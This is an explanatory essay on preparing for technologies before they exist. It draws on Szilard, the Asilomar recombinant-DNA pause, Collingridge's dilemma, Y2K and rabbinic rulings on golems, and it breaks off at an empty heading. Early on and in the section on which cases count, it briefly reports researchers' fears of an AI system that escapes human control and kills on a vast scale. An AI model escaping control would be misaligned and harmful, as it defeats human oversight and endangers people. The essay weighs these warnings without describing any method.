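# Preparing for Technologies Before They Exist: Historical Cases, How to Judge Them, and Their Bearing on AI Risk

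## What does it mean to prepare for a technology that does not exist yet?

Preparing for a technology before it exists means taking steps against a harm that nobody can cause yet. In the 1970s, biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they had agreed on safety rules. Cryptographers began replacing codes that only a large quantum computer could break, before anyone had built one. Others only warned, and some of them warned of things that never came.

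Artificial intelligence makes this record matter to more than historians. In September 2026, several AI researchers said publicly that the technology might kill everyone. According to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put it at about 50%.

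Some writers reply that similar alarms have been raised before. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls AI the latest in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include the *New Republic*'s 1964 announcement of an age of famine and forecasts in the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain four billion people. The investor Marc Andreessen claims in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, adds fears of "grey goo" (runaway microscopic machines that eat the world), genetically modified "Frankenfoods" and killer robots. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, draws the more optimistic lesson that technology has tended to make lives better.

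The other camp cites different cases. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for years, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that many people who raised alarms about past technologies were wrong, but some were right, and that nuclear weapons turned out to be real (testimony on openparliament.ca). Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide* recalls that the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that the greenhouse effect had arrived. His fellow panellists said there was still time to respond, but governments let most of that time pass. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that the people whose claims about AI sounded wildest have been right for ten years. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web on their own and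 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots.

Neither list is a fair sample, and each mixes very different kinds of items. Lewis lists population forecasts alongside the zombie apocalypse. He also exempts nuclear weapons from his rule, a large exemption because at least one physicist foresaw them before anybody knew how to build one. Light bulbs and cars were already on sale when people panicked about them, and Hansen was talking about fuels that the world had burned for generations. Bregman's best evidence concerns what AI can do, so it shows that certain forecasters judged the technology well, but not whether they are right about catastrophe.

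### Stories, warnings and actions

Much of the muddle comes from treating three things as one.

A story imagines a technology. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965) the world's telephone network wakes up and takes control.

A warning is a claim that a technology could do harm in the real world. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000), for example, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might wipe out humanity.

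An action is something a person does because of a warning. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction and by 1936 had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

Each of them can fail in a different way. Clarke made no claim about real telephones, so the ordinary behaviour of the telephone network doesn't count against him. The *Wired* essay did make a claim, which later evidence can support or undermine. Szilard was right about the bomb, but that doesn't settle whether keeping his patent secret changed anything. People can respond to a correct warning with a useless action, or respond to a mistaken one by building something they turn out to need for other reasons.

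The three do affect one another. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, a blog post, traces today's alarm about AI to the plot device in Clarke's story, which it says has grown into something close to a religious movement. Philip Ball is more careful in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He notes that the warnings of autumn 2026 were not new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and argues that a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines has primed the public to accept them from people in the industry. That tradition may well explain why a warning catches on, but a warning with disreputable origins may still be true.

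Stories can also make a warning harder to take seriously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell went to Geneva in 2015 to argue for a global ban on autonomous weapons. As Lisa Margonelli recounts in *Governance of the Inconceivable*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he came to think that press pictures of *Terminator*-style robots were misleading the public into treating the weapons as science fiction. He responded with another story, working with a group of artists and funders to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about such weapons that millions of people have watched. Russell used a story to support a warning in the hope of prompting an action, and judging any one of the three would not settle how to judge the other two.

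### The terms

A *speculative alarm* is a public warning about harm from a technology that does not yet exist or work. *Early preparation* is action people take in response to such a warning before the technology arrives, including rules, bans, secrecy, research and defences. Some people who prepare never go public, such as Szilard, whose aim was to keep his idea secret.

*Lead time* is the number of years between the preparation and the arrival of the technology. Szilard had about a decade. If the technology has not arrived yet, lead time can only be measured to its expected arrival date, so it changes whenever forecasters revise that date.

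A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that later evidence shows was not there. The absence of a disaster so far is not enough to show this, because the disaster may only be late, or somebody may have prevented it. A *missed warning* occurs when someone points out a real danger early and the people who could act do not. Common Dreams gives Hansen's testimony as an example. If hardly anyone noticed a danger in time, that is a failure of foresight rather than a missed warning, because there was no warning to act on.

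The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had nobody prepared. Nobody can observe it, and most disagreements about past cases are about it. Two examples in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, show that it is harder to judge in some cases than in others. Before new particle accelerators started up near New York and Geneva, a few physicists worried that collisions between heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts studied the question and became confident enough to go ahead. Since their study did not alter the collisions, the absence of catastrophe is fairly direct evidence about the danger. The recombinant DNA experiments also resumed without catastrophe, but under tighter laboratory rules, so the outcome could mean either that the rules contained a real danger or that there was none. The article adds a third possibility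 for both cases, that people took a perilous step and were lucky.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Preparing for a technology before it exists means acting when little is known about it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, gave the standard statement of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

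The two halves have different causes. Knowledge comes late because many of a technology's effects appear only after firms have turned it into products and sold it widely, and people have rearranged their lives around it. Nobody could have predicted the smog of Los Angeles by inspecting one early car. Control becomes difficult because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first, and owners, workers and customers acquire an interest in keeping it as it is. Regulators eventually cleaned up car exhausts, but only after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

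Anyone worried about a technology that does not exist yet is at the very start of this sequence. Preparing this early is attractive because the technology looks easy to steer. No industry is lobbying, no customer has to give anything up, and a handful of researchers may be able to settle the matter among themselves. But they have to guess what the technology will be and which of its effects will do harm. They may defend against a machine that no one ever builds, draft a rule for the wrong version of the technology, or stop something that would have done a great deal of good.

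Present-day arguments about AI policy tend to address one half of the dilemma and neglect the other. Mani Basharzad, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, wants governments to do nothing about AI until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. He argues that rules based on what might happen stifle innovation and shelter established firms. The Heritage Foundation's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026) predicts that AI will be more transformational than computers, the internet and mobile phones combined, but still advises against acting first and asking questions later, given the long history of misguided technology policy. Both make a fair point about how little is known in advance, but waiting is also risky, because by the time the evidence is clear, a large industry may depend on the technology causing the harm.

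Which mistake is worse depends a good deal on whether it can be corrected later. The *UCLA Law Review* article counts pollution control in rich democracies as a broad success even though regulation usually ran behind the problem, but it adds that catching up works only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. People who expect AI's harms to resemble those of car exhaust can reasonably wait for data. Hubinger and Irving expect a harm that nobody would be around to correct, so the advice to wait is useless to them. The two groups could agree on every historical case and still disagree about whether AI's harms could be corrected.

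Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, rather than giving up on control. He defined the *control cost* of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs. It also helps if people can discover an error quickly and if being wrong makes little difference to the final result. He had power stations and irrigation schemes in mind, but the same test applies equally well to precautions. A one-year pause that lapses by itself is easy to undo, whereas a treaty or a new agency is hard to undo and tends to attract defenders.

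He also described a trap for people who prepare too much, which he called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume high future demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy. The forecast then looks correct, and the planners build again. Preparing for something can thus help bring it about, and spoil the evidence that might have shown the preparation was a mistake.

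Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, point out that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who holds power, and that Collingridge never defined "early" and "late" very precisely. They also think more can be known early than he supposed. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so outsiders can debate its aims before it has any effects to measure.

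The *UCLA Law Review* article tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience and finds it real, but stronger for some technologies than for others. Early control has gone better where a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or where engineers could build precaution into a small number of closely watched facilities. Civilian nuclear power fits the second case, although Collingridge thought it the strongest example of his dilemma. By the article's figures, even Chernobyl, with some 4,000 projected cancer deaths, killed fewer people than American coal plants did in 2010 alone. Early control has also gone better where the danger lies in the research itself, as with recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, because funders can withhold money and the scientists mostly know one another.

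Regulation is also harder when a technology's name covers many different activities, as the article says of nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. A rule based on the name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers can get around it, as they did with poorly written laws against cloning. By this reasoning, good results from the biologists' pause would be weak evidence that a pause in AI research would go as well.

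### Which cases count

A historical case is relevant here if the feared technology was absent or unproven when people spoke or acted, and if enough has happened since to judge the outcome at least in part. Atomic bombs in the 1930s, engineered microbes in the early 1970s and self-replicating nanomachines all meet both conditions. So do the artificial servants of legend, though that record contains many stories and few actions. Code-breaking quantum computers also qualify, because cryptographers have had decades to prepare for them, and we can partly judge whether that time was well spent.

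The first condition excludes most of the famous panics. Workers who smashed looms already knew what looms did, so their fears are useful mainly as a contrast. The condition also excludes some responses to the atomic bomb. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* compares the AI warnings of 2026 with an editorial the magazine ran days after Hiroshima, which called for world government as the only protection against atomic war. That editorial was written after the bomb had destroyed a city. Szilard, who was reacting to the idea of such a weapon a decade earlier, is a closer parallel to someone who worries about a machine no one has built.

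Stricter criteria would leave very few cases. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looks for past efforts against a new kind of danger that called for a complicated prediction and that leading scientists did not take very seriously. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions*, researchers followed up 20 leads on people who had acted a decade or more ahead. They judged six worth pursuing and found none that clearly matched Szilard. Most of the others had acted later or could see as they went along whether their solution was working. The shortness of the list might mean that such efforts usually fail, which would be bad news for anyone attempting one now, or only that few people have tried.

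AI is now only partly a technology that does not exist yet. Bostrom's 2014 alarm was speculative in the plain sense, because he was writing about machines that did not exist. Today more than a billion people use AI systems, and people who fear losing their jobs to AI are afraid of systems already in use. But the system that Hubinger and Irving fear, one that escapes human control and kills on a vast scale, does not exist yet.

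## How can one tell whether preparation helped, was wasted or did harm?

Asking whether an early preparation "worked" runs several questions together. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pulls them apart. She was studying the 1975 meeting at which biologists agreed safety rules for recombinant DNA, but her questions fit any case:

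- Was the prediction right?
- Was it reasonable on the evidence people had then?
- Did the action meet its immediate goal?
- Did it reduce the danger?
- Would it have reduced the danger, had the danger been real?
- What were the side effects?

Even judging whether the prediction was right is hard, because most careful warnings are about probabilities. Grace notes that the biologists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster more likely than not. Someone who puts a danger at 10% is not proved wrong when it fails to appear. She adds, correctly, that anyone who put the risk lower still made the better prediction, but one case is only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The chance of no disaster is 90% if the true risk is 10%, and 99% if it is 1%.

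Whether a prediction was reasonable depends on what could have been known when it was made, and later experts are not much help in judging this. Grace found that biologists still disagree about whether their colleagues in 1975 should have known better. She also doubts that a consensus among them would settle the question, since later scientists have more facts but may not reason any better.

To avoid mistaking luck for good planning, one can ask what would have happened if the danger had been real. The answer depends on the kind of danger as well as on the precaution. Grace imagines organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would remove half the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but if it would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by about a month.

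### What makes early efforts unpromising

Grace also wanted to know whether efforts like today's AI safety work had ever succeeded, so she needed a description of what makes them look hopeless. Alexander Berger, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave her six features. The danger is novel, so old remedies may not work. Few highly credentialed scientists are worried about it. The prediction is more complex than the basic physics of climate change. The response is specific to the danger and has little value if the danger never comes. Feedback is scarce, so people must get the response right more or less at the first attempt. People also start early, which for Grace meant at least fifteen years before they expect the event.

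People can get feedback on a preparation before any disaster happens by measuring something that determines the risk. Grace gives the example of the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If scientists are confident that carbon dioxide levels determine the risk of the current stopping, they can check whether a policy works by measuring carbon dioxide, even if the current never stops. Getting feedback is a serious problem only when there is nothing like this to measure.

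MIRI had already asked a researcher to develop the same worry as an objection to its own mission. *Can we know what to do about AI?* asks how anyone could know what to do about AI so far in advance, even if it is somewhat likely to arrive later this century. Historians can test this objection by looking at past efforts that had most of Berger's six features. If such efforts have gone well, the objection is much weaker.

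### What a search of history found

AI Impacts tried this in the 2020 survey that found no clear match for Szilard. Its researchers gathered their 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. One of them, Rick Korzekwa, then spent about 30 minutes on each lead and rated it from 0 to 10 on Berger's features and on the severity of the threat. A high score meant that a case closely resembled an early effort made with little to guide it, not that the effort succeeded.

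The overall score was a weighted average. Lead time had a weight of 20, lack of feedback 10, complexity of prediction 5, novelty 3, and severity, scientific concern and specificity 2 each. Lead time and lack of feedback together made up about two thirds of the total weight.

Szilard, whom AI Impacts included for comparison, scored 7.24. Among the leads, Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes scored highest, at 7.11, followed by Open Quantum Safe, a project to build codes that quantum computers cannot break, at 6.80. The supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union came last, with 3.22 in the table of results and 3.0 in the text. Asilomar, the other comparison case, has 5.70 in the table and 5.6 in the text. AI Impacts gives the average as 5.6, which fits the table only if the two comparison cases are included.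 The 19 leads that Korzekwa was able to score average about 5.5.

The average score for lack of feedback was only 3.8, and no case scored above 7, so people who prepared for distant dangers could usually learn as they went. This was true even in cases where Korzekwa had expected them not to. Planners for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who built a mountain stronghold against invasion, could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked.

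AI Impacts offers two readings of the survey. Feedback may be abundant in nearly every field, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect to find some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because a mistake with a sufficiently powerful system could be the last one. The survey cannot show which reading is right, because the first extrapolates from past cases and the second rests on an argument about AI that cases such as hurricanes and fortresses cannot test.

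The scores are uncertain. Korzekwa gave a low and a high estimate for each case, and the high one was on average 80% above the low one. More than half the leads had a high estimate above Szilard's score, so a few more hours of reading could easily put another lead in first place. The results also depend on the weights. AI Impacts reports that its cases fell short mainly on feedback and lead time, but lead time had the highest average rating of all the features. Its shortfall looks large mostly because it is weighted so heavily.

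Selection bias is also a problem with such cases. In a comment under *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Carl Shulman pointed out that many of the people on an earlier list of those who had acted on long-range predictions are known because they were prescient or had an impact. Forgotten efforts probably include a larger share of failures, so a list drawn from memory and web searches can show that a kind of success is possible, but it's a poor guide to how often it happens.

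### How preparation can do harm

If preparation is wasted, people lose only what they spent on it. Harmful preparation leaves the world worse off than if nobody had acted, which can happen in several ways.

The worst harm preparation can do is to hasten the technology. If you warn people that a machine would be dangerously powerful, some of them will want it for that power. This concern matters most for the atomic bomb and AI, both discussed later.

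A more ordinary harm is losing the technology's benefits. A pause stops good experiments along with bad ones, and Grace judges that the biologists' moratorium slowed promising research. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have been treated sooner.

Preparation can also divert effort from a worse threat. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the 1975 meeting, told Grace that worry about weapons made with recombinant DNA had probably reduced concern about natural ones, which are likely still more effective. Grace could not say how large the effect was.

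False reassurance is a subtler risk. After the meeting, researchers developed laboratory bacteria that were supposed to be unable to survive in the wild, but they proved hardier than believed. The mistake did no known damage, since the experiments were fairly safe anyway. If the experiments had been dangerous, scientists who trusted the weakened bacteria might have gone ahead with work they would otherwise have refused.

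Finally, a preparation that looks foolish afterwards can discredit later warnings. In *An echo of Y2K*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2009) recalls that self-described sceptics about global warming mostly went along with the official worry over the Year 2000 computer fault, then routinely mocked it as soon as the date had passed quietly. He offers this as an observation and invites correction. His account shows that the sceptics found the episode useful, but not how many people it persuaded.

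### A worked example

Whether a preparation was a good bet depends on how the gains and harms combine. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a new technology might cause a disaster with a loss of 10,000 units, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A preparation made today uses 10 units. It has a 30% chance of still fitting the technology when it arrives, and if it fits, it averts 20% of the loss. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 10,000, or 60 units. Subtracting the 10 units used leaves an expected gain of 50.

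Now suppose that the preparation also draws attention to the technology and speeds it up, leaving less time for everything else that might have made it safe. The full sum is then:

net value = (*p* × *f* × *s* × *L*) − *C* − (*q* × *L*)

Here *p* is the chance of the danger, *f* the chance that the preparation still fits, *s* the share of the loss averted, *L* the loss and *C* the cost. *q* is the added chance of disaster from speeding up the technology, after allowing for any protection the preparation gives.

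| Illustrative case | *p* | *f* | *s* | *L* | *C* | *q* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | +50 |
| Danger ten times less likely | 1% | 30% | 20% | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| Preparation rarely fits | 10% | 3% | 20% | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| Preparation speeds the technology up | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | −50 |
| The same, with a disaster ten times worse | 10% | 30% | 20% | 100,000 | 10 | 1% | −410 |

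The chance of danger, the fit and the share averted multiply together, so a low value for any of them can make the benefit trivial. If one of them fell to a sixth of its starting value, the gain would disappear. If it fell to zero, the loss would be at most the 10 spent.

The result is far more sensitive to the speeding-up term. Half a percentage point of added risk cancels the whole gain, and a full point turns +50 into −50. This is because the added risk applies to the entire loss, whereas the benefit is the loss multiplied by three fractions.

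In the last row, the disaster is ten times worse, yet the case for preparing is weaker. With a loss that large, the cost of the work hardly matters, and the case depends on whether the chance of averting the disaster (0.6% here) exceeds the chance of causing one. People often argue that enormous stakes justify the effort even if the chance of helping is slim, but this holds only if the chance of causing a disaster is smaller still.

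The result can also turn negative if the cost includes benefits that people have to forgo. A pause that delays a useful technology, at a loss of 100, would also take the starting case to −50. Side benefits raise the result. If the preparation produces safer laboratories or better computers worth 10, they offset its cost, and preparing is not a mistake even if the chance of danger is tiny. General preparation has this advantage over specific preparation.

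### Which work is worth doing early

The longer the lead time, the less likely a specific preparation is to still fit. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may later learn that AI was not the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she understood the risks better. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a distant risk is therefore worth more the later it is done.

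Ord thinks that other things are not equal, and that some kinds of work gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is headed in the right direction, since the harm from a wrong direction builds up over time. Another is self-improvement, such as training, which helps in all the years that follow. A third is growth. He suggests that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could very well produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, skills and political influence also stay useful when the forecast changes, because people can redirect them.

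Some research also has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring many researchers in the final year could not make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most, so they give only weak support for starting decades ahead.

Ord concludes that specific research done in 2014 might plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. These are order-of-magnitude guesses with no data behind them. He also warns that a movement that expands too fast may change its values or collapse. In terms of the worked example, recruiting people to worry about a technology could also raise *q*.

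Ord allows for some specific work early on, because it can show whether a risk is credible and win the subject academic respect. In a later postscript, he added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct work now as a hedge against the danger arriving sooner than expected. In that case, few people will have worked on it, so each extra hour will have counted for more.

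That hedge has since become more important for AI. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, at least 25 years away. By August 2026, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ord, Ord's own median for AI that could transform the world was 2038, and he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that the whole community should plan around that uncertainty with a portfolio of work, in which some people prepare for an early arrival while others build things that take many years.

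### Why successful prevention looks like waste

If people go ahead with the preparation in the worked example's starting case, the danger turns out not to be real nine times in ten. In most of the remaining cases, the preparation no longer fits. It averts some loss only three times in a hundred, so an auditor who looks at results will conclude 97 times in a hundred that the money bought nothing, even though the decision was a good one given the example's numbers.

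Hindsight bias makes the auditor's mistake feel natural. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe it was more predictable than it was. In retrospect, the same danger seems clearly remote if no disaster followed and obvious if one did.

Prevention that succeeds completely is even harder to recognise because the absence of a disaster doesn't by itself show whether the precautions were needed, as with the recombinant DNA rules. Better evidence comes from somewhere that faced the same threat and did little about it, or from faults that engineers found and then repaired.

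The dispute over the Year 2000 (Y2K) fault has both kinds of evidence. The computers already existed, so this was not preparation for a future technology. But it should be one of the easier cases to judge, because everyone knew exactly when the danger would arrive and some countries prepared far less than others.

The Y2K fault arose because early programmers recorded years with two digits to save scarce storage, so a program that compared dates could mistake 2000 for 1900. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join an infant class in 1992 because her birth year was stored as "88". People feared that millions of such errors would occur at once on 1 January 2000 and bring down power, banking and air traffic control.

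Governments and firms spent heavily to prevent Year 2000 computer failures. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates the American cost at $100 billion. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2004) cites estimates of 12 billion Australian dollars for Australia and as much as 500 billion US dollars for the world. Little went wrong when the date changed. The committee lists delayed Medicare payments, some double-billing by credit card companies, trouble with emergency calls in several places and a degraded spy satellite, but no serious disruption.

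### Was the Year 2000 repair worth the money?

Thomas, who led international Y2K services at the accounting firm Deloitte, argues that the repairs prevented real failures. He had a professional stake in that view, but some of his evidence comes from tests run before anyone knew the outcome. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out.

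The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About a tenth of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three machines, had a fault. This result gives some support both to the view that preparation helped and to the view that it was wasted. The faults mattered because Kraft would have had to stop any production line that it could not monitor, but finding them meant checking hundreds of sound machines.

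Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, citing the countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. None of these places had serious trouble, and neither did the many small American firms that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have repaired faults as they appeared, an approach called "fix on failure", and thoroughly checked only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop.

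The Senate committee admits it was surprised by how few problems appeared abroad, and suggests several explanations. Foreign countries may have made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and they could learn from countries that had made repairs earlier. Some turned their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix. Governments also under-reported problems. On the official international website, 32 countries declared no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many.

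Quiggin answers that Italy was full of computers, and that countries with older machines should have fared worse if the standard account was right. He also asks why, if latecomers could borrow the leaders' solutions, Australia did not do the same. That is a fair question for Australia, but not every country can wait for another to go first. The comparison with Italy is strong evidence against the need to check every fax machine and microwave oven, but weaker evidence against the need to repair payroll systems and power stations, because the Italians worked on their critical systems too.

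If the effort is judged by what was known at the time, the two sides disagree more in tone than in substance. The Senate committee says that what it heard in 1998 and early 1999 justified the effort. Experts then expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, alarms and machinery) to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the forecast to 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

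Quiggin says that the evidence for a cheaper approach was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that about 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations began processing dates in the next financial year, but no critical system had failed. One could accept both positions and conclude that it was reasonable to start the programme but unreasonable not to scale it back.

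Quiggin published his doubts in 1998 and 1999, before the outcome was known. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury had thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

Grace asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. In this case, the most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, which, according to Quiggin, nobody could have repaired without scrapping much of the equipment that contained them. If the worst forecasts had been correct, the repair programme would therefore have done little to prevent the catastrophe that was a major reason for it.

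The side effects were large and mostly welcome. Organisations replaced old systems, managers learned how much they depended on computers, and American emergency agencies revised their disaster plans. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* describes an unplanned change, in which American companies hired Indian firms to fix their code and kept hiring them afterwards. How much credit the repair deserves depends on how soon these changes would have happened anyway.

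Y2K preparation seems to have been partly useful and partly wasted. In The Irish Times' *Y2K*, the technology writer Robert Cringely guesses that about half the money was wasted, but he still thinks it was worth spending. The evidence from both Kraft and Italy fits his general view, though not necessarily his fraction. Careful work on critical systems probably prevented expensive failures, while much of the checking elsewhere found either no problems or ones that a technician could have fixed in January 2000.

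Quiggin explains the excess by who would have been blamed. A manager who argued for waiting had little to gain if that saved money, and risked a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who ordered a complete overhaul was safe, because they could always credit the overhaul if nothing went wrong at the new year. Managers face the same incentive wherever people can see prevention but not waste, so preparation by many careful organisations is weaker evidence of danger than it appears.

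Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K* and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Programmers in large organisations remembered a huge effort that fixed many bugs, while small businesses remembered a worry that came to nothing. Governments had done little to settle the matter. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits.

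## Did anyone prepare for golems, homunculi and robots?

People have told stories about artificial servants for well over a thousand years, but very few prepared for the stories to come true. The clearest exception is a small group of rabbis who worked out how the law should treat an artificially created man. Nobody could build such a being, and the work required few resources, but other scholars still cite them.

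### The man made by Rava

The rabbis started from a few lines in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate (Sanhedrin 65b). In Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a sage named Rava created a man and sent him to a colleague, R. Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man, got no reply, concluded that another sage had made him, and ordered him back to dust. Two other sages studied the Book of Creation, a mystical text, every Sabbath eve, and so produced a calf, which they ate. Later writers called such an artificial man a *golem*, from a Hebrew word for unformed matter.

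The Talmud comes closer to permitting the creation of living things than to banning it. A little further on, it prescribes death by stoning for real sorcery, forbids conjuring tricks without punishing them, and allows what the two sages did with the calf. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, adds that Menahem Meiri, a thirteenth-century scholar in Provence, extended the permission to anyone who could create living things by natural means. The law punished sorcerers for using a forbidden method, regardless of what they made with it.

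### May a golem pray, and may one destroy it?

Tzvi Ashkenazi, a former chief rabbi of Amsterdam, brought the golem into Jewish law in 1712 by asking whether one could count towards the ten men needed for certain prayers, according to Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025). He had a family reason to be curious, because people said his ancestor Elijah of Chełm, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi, had made a golem.

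Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?* gives Ashkenazi's ruling in full. The argument for counting a golem is that the Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, so a righteous man's handiwork might count as his offspring and therefore as an Israelite. The argument against is that the Bible says God will be sanctified among the children of Israel, and a golem is not obviously one of them. Ashkenazi decided the question from the fact that Zeira destroyed the man Rava had made. Zeira would not have done so if the man had been useful for making up a quorum, so Ashkenazi concluded that a golem does not count.

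The argument holds only if destroying the man was not murder, since murder would have been wrong whether he was useful or not. Ashkenazi addressed this with the verse in Genesis that forbids shedding human blood. Its Hebrew can also mean "man within man", and he took it to cover only a human being who had formed inside another, as a foetus does. Rava's man had not formed in a womb, so Ashkenazi concluded that destroying him was not bloodshed.

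Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, also excluded the golem from the quorum, but because it had no intelligence. He considered the objection that Rava's man could presumably hear, since Rava had sent him on an errand, and that Jewish law regards a person who can hear but not speak as fully competent. Emden answered that anyone who truly heard language would be able to speak it, and that Rava's man only followed gestures, like a dog that has learned to fetch. In a second article, Grossman reports that Emden concluded a golem cannot rank above a deaf-mute, an insane person or a child, none of whom counted towards the ten.

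Grossman quotes no ruling from Emden on murder. A later rabbi, Gershon Henoch Leiner of Radzyn, ruled on it using a similar test of ability. He called Rava's man a beast in human form that it is permissible to kill, but he thought a perfectly righteous maker could create a genuine man.

Three centuries later, Emden's test no longer excludes every artificial being, because it relied on the golem's failure to converse and chatbots can converse. Descartes, whom the Sefaria page also quotes, made a similar assumption in 1637 when he wrote that no machine could ever give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. Ashkenazi's test depends on where a being came from, which no improvement in software changes. But a child grown in an artificial womb would fail it, which is a problem for the test.

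Ashkenazi's reasoning also has a weak point, which Tzadok HaKohen of Lublin found in the nineteenth century. Zeira might have destroyed the man because he was dangerous. If so, the destruction is no evidence that a golem isn't human, as J. David Bleich explains in an article excerpted on Sefaria.

### The nearest thing to a safety rule

Tzadok had in mind the danger in a story that Emden had recorded from his father. Elijah's golem kept growing until Elijah feared it would destroy the universe. He pulled the holy name from its forehead and the golem crumbled to dust, but it scarred his face in the process.

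Tzadok concluded from this that, as a general rule, such a creature should be made only for a particular need and returned to dust immediately afterwards. He used this rule to explain the calf, suggesting that the sages made it on the eve of the Sabbath and ate it on the Sabbath so that it had no time to grow dangerous.

This precaution would be sensible if the servant grew, but it appears in a journal of Tzadok's dreams, and no such servant existed. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) retells an older legend in which the sage Ben Sira and his companions made a man who could speak. The man himself begged them never to repeat the experiment. They erased a letter from his forehead, and he turned to ashes.

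The contemporary Israeli rabbi Yuval Cherlow, whom Grossman also quotes, disagrees with Tzadok. He holds that research is generally permitted unless someone can point unambiguously to the harm it will cause. This position is easier for him to hold because he also believes that nobody will ever create human-level artificial intelligence.

### Alchemists and talking heads

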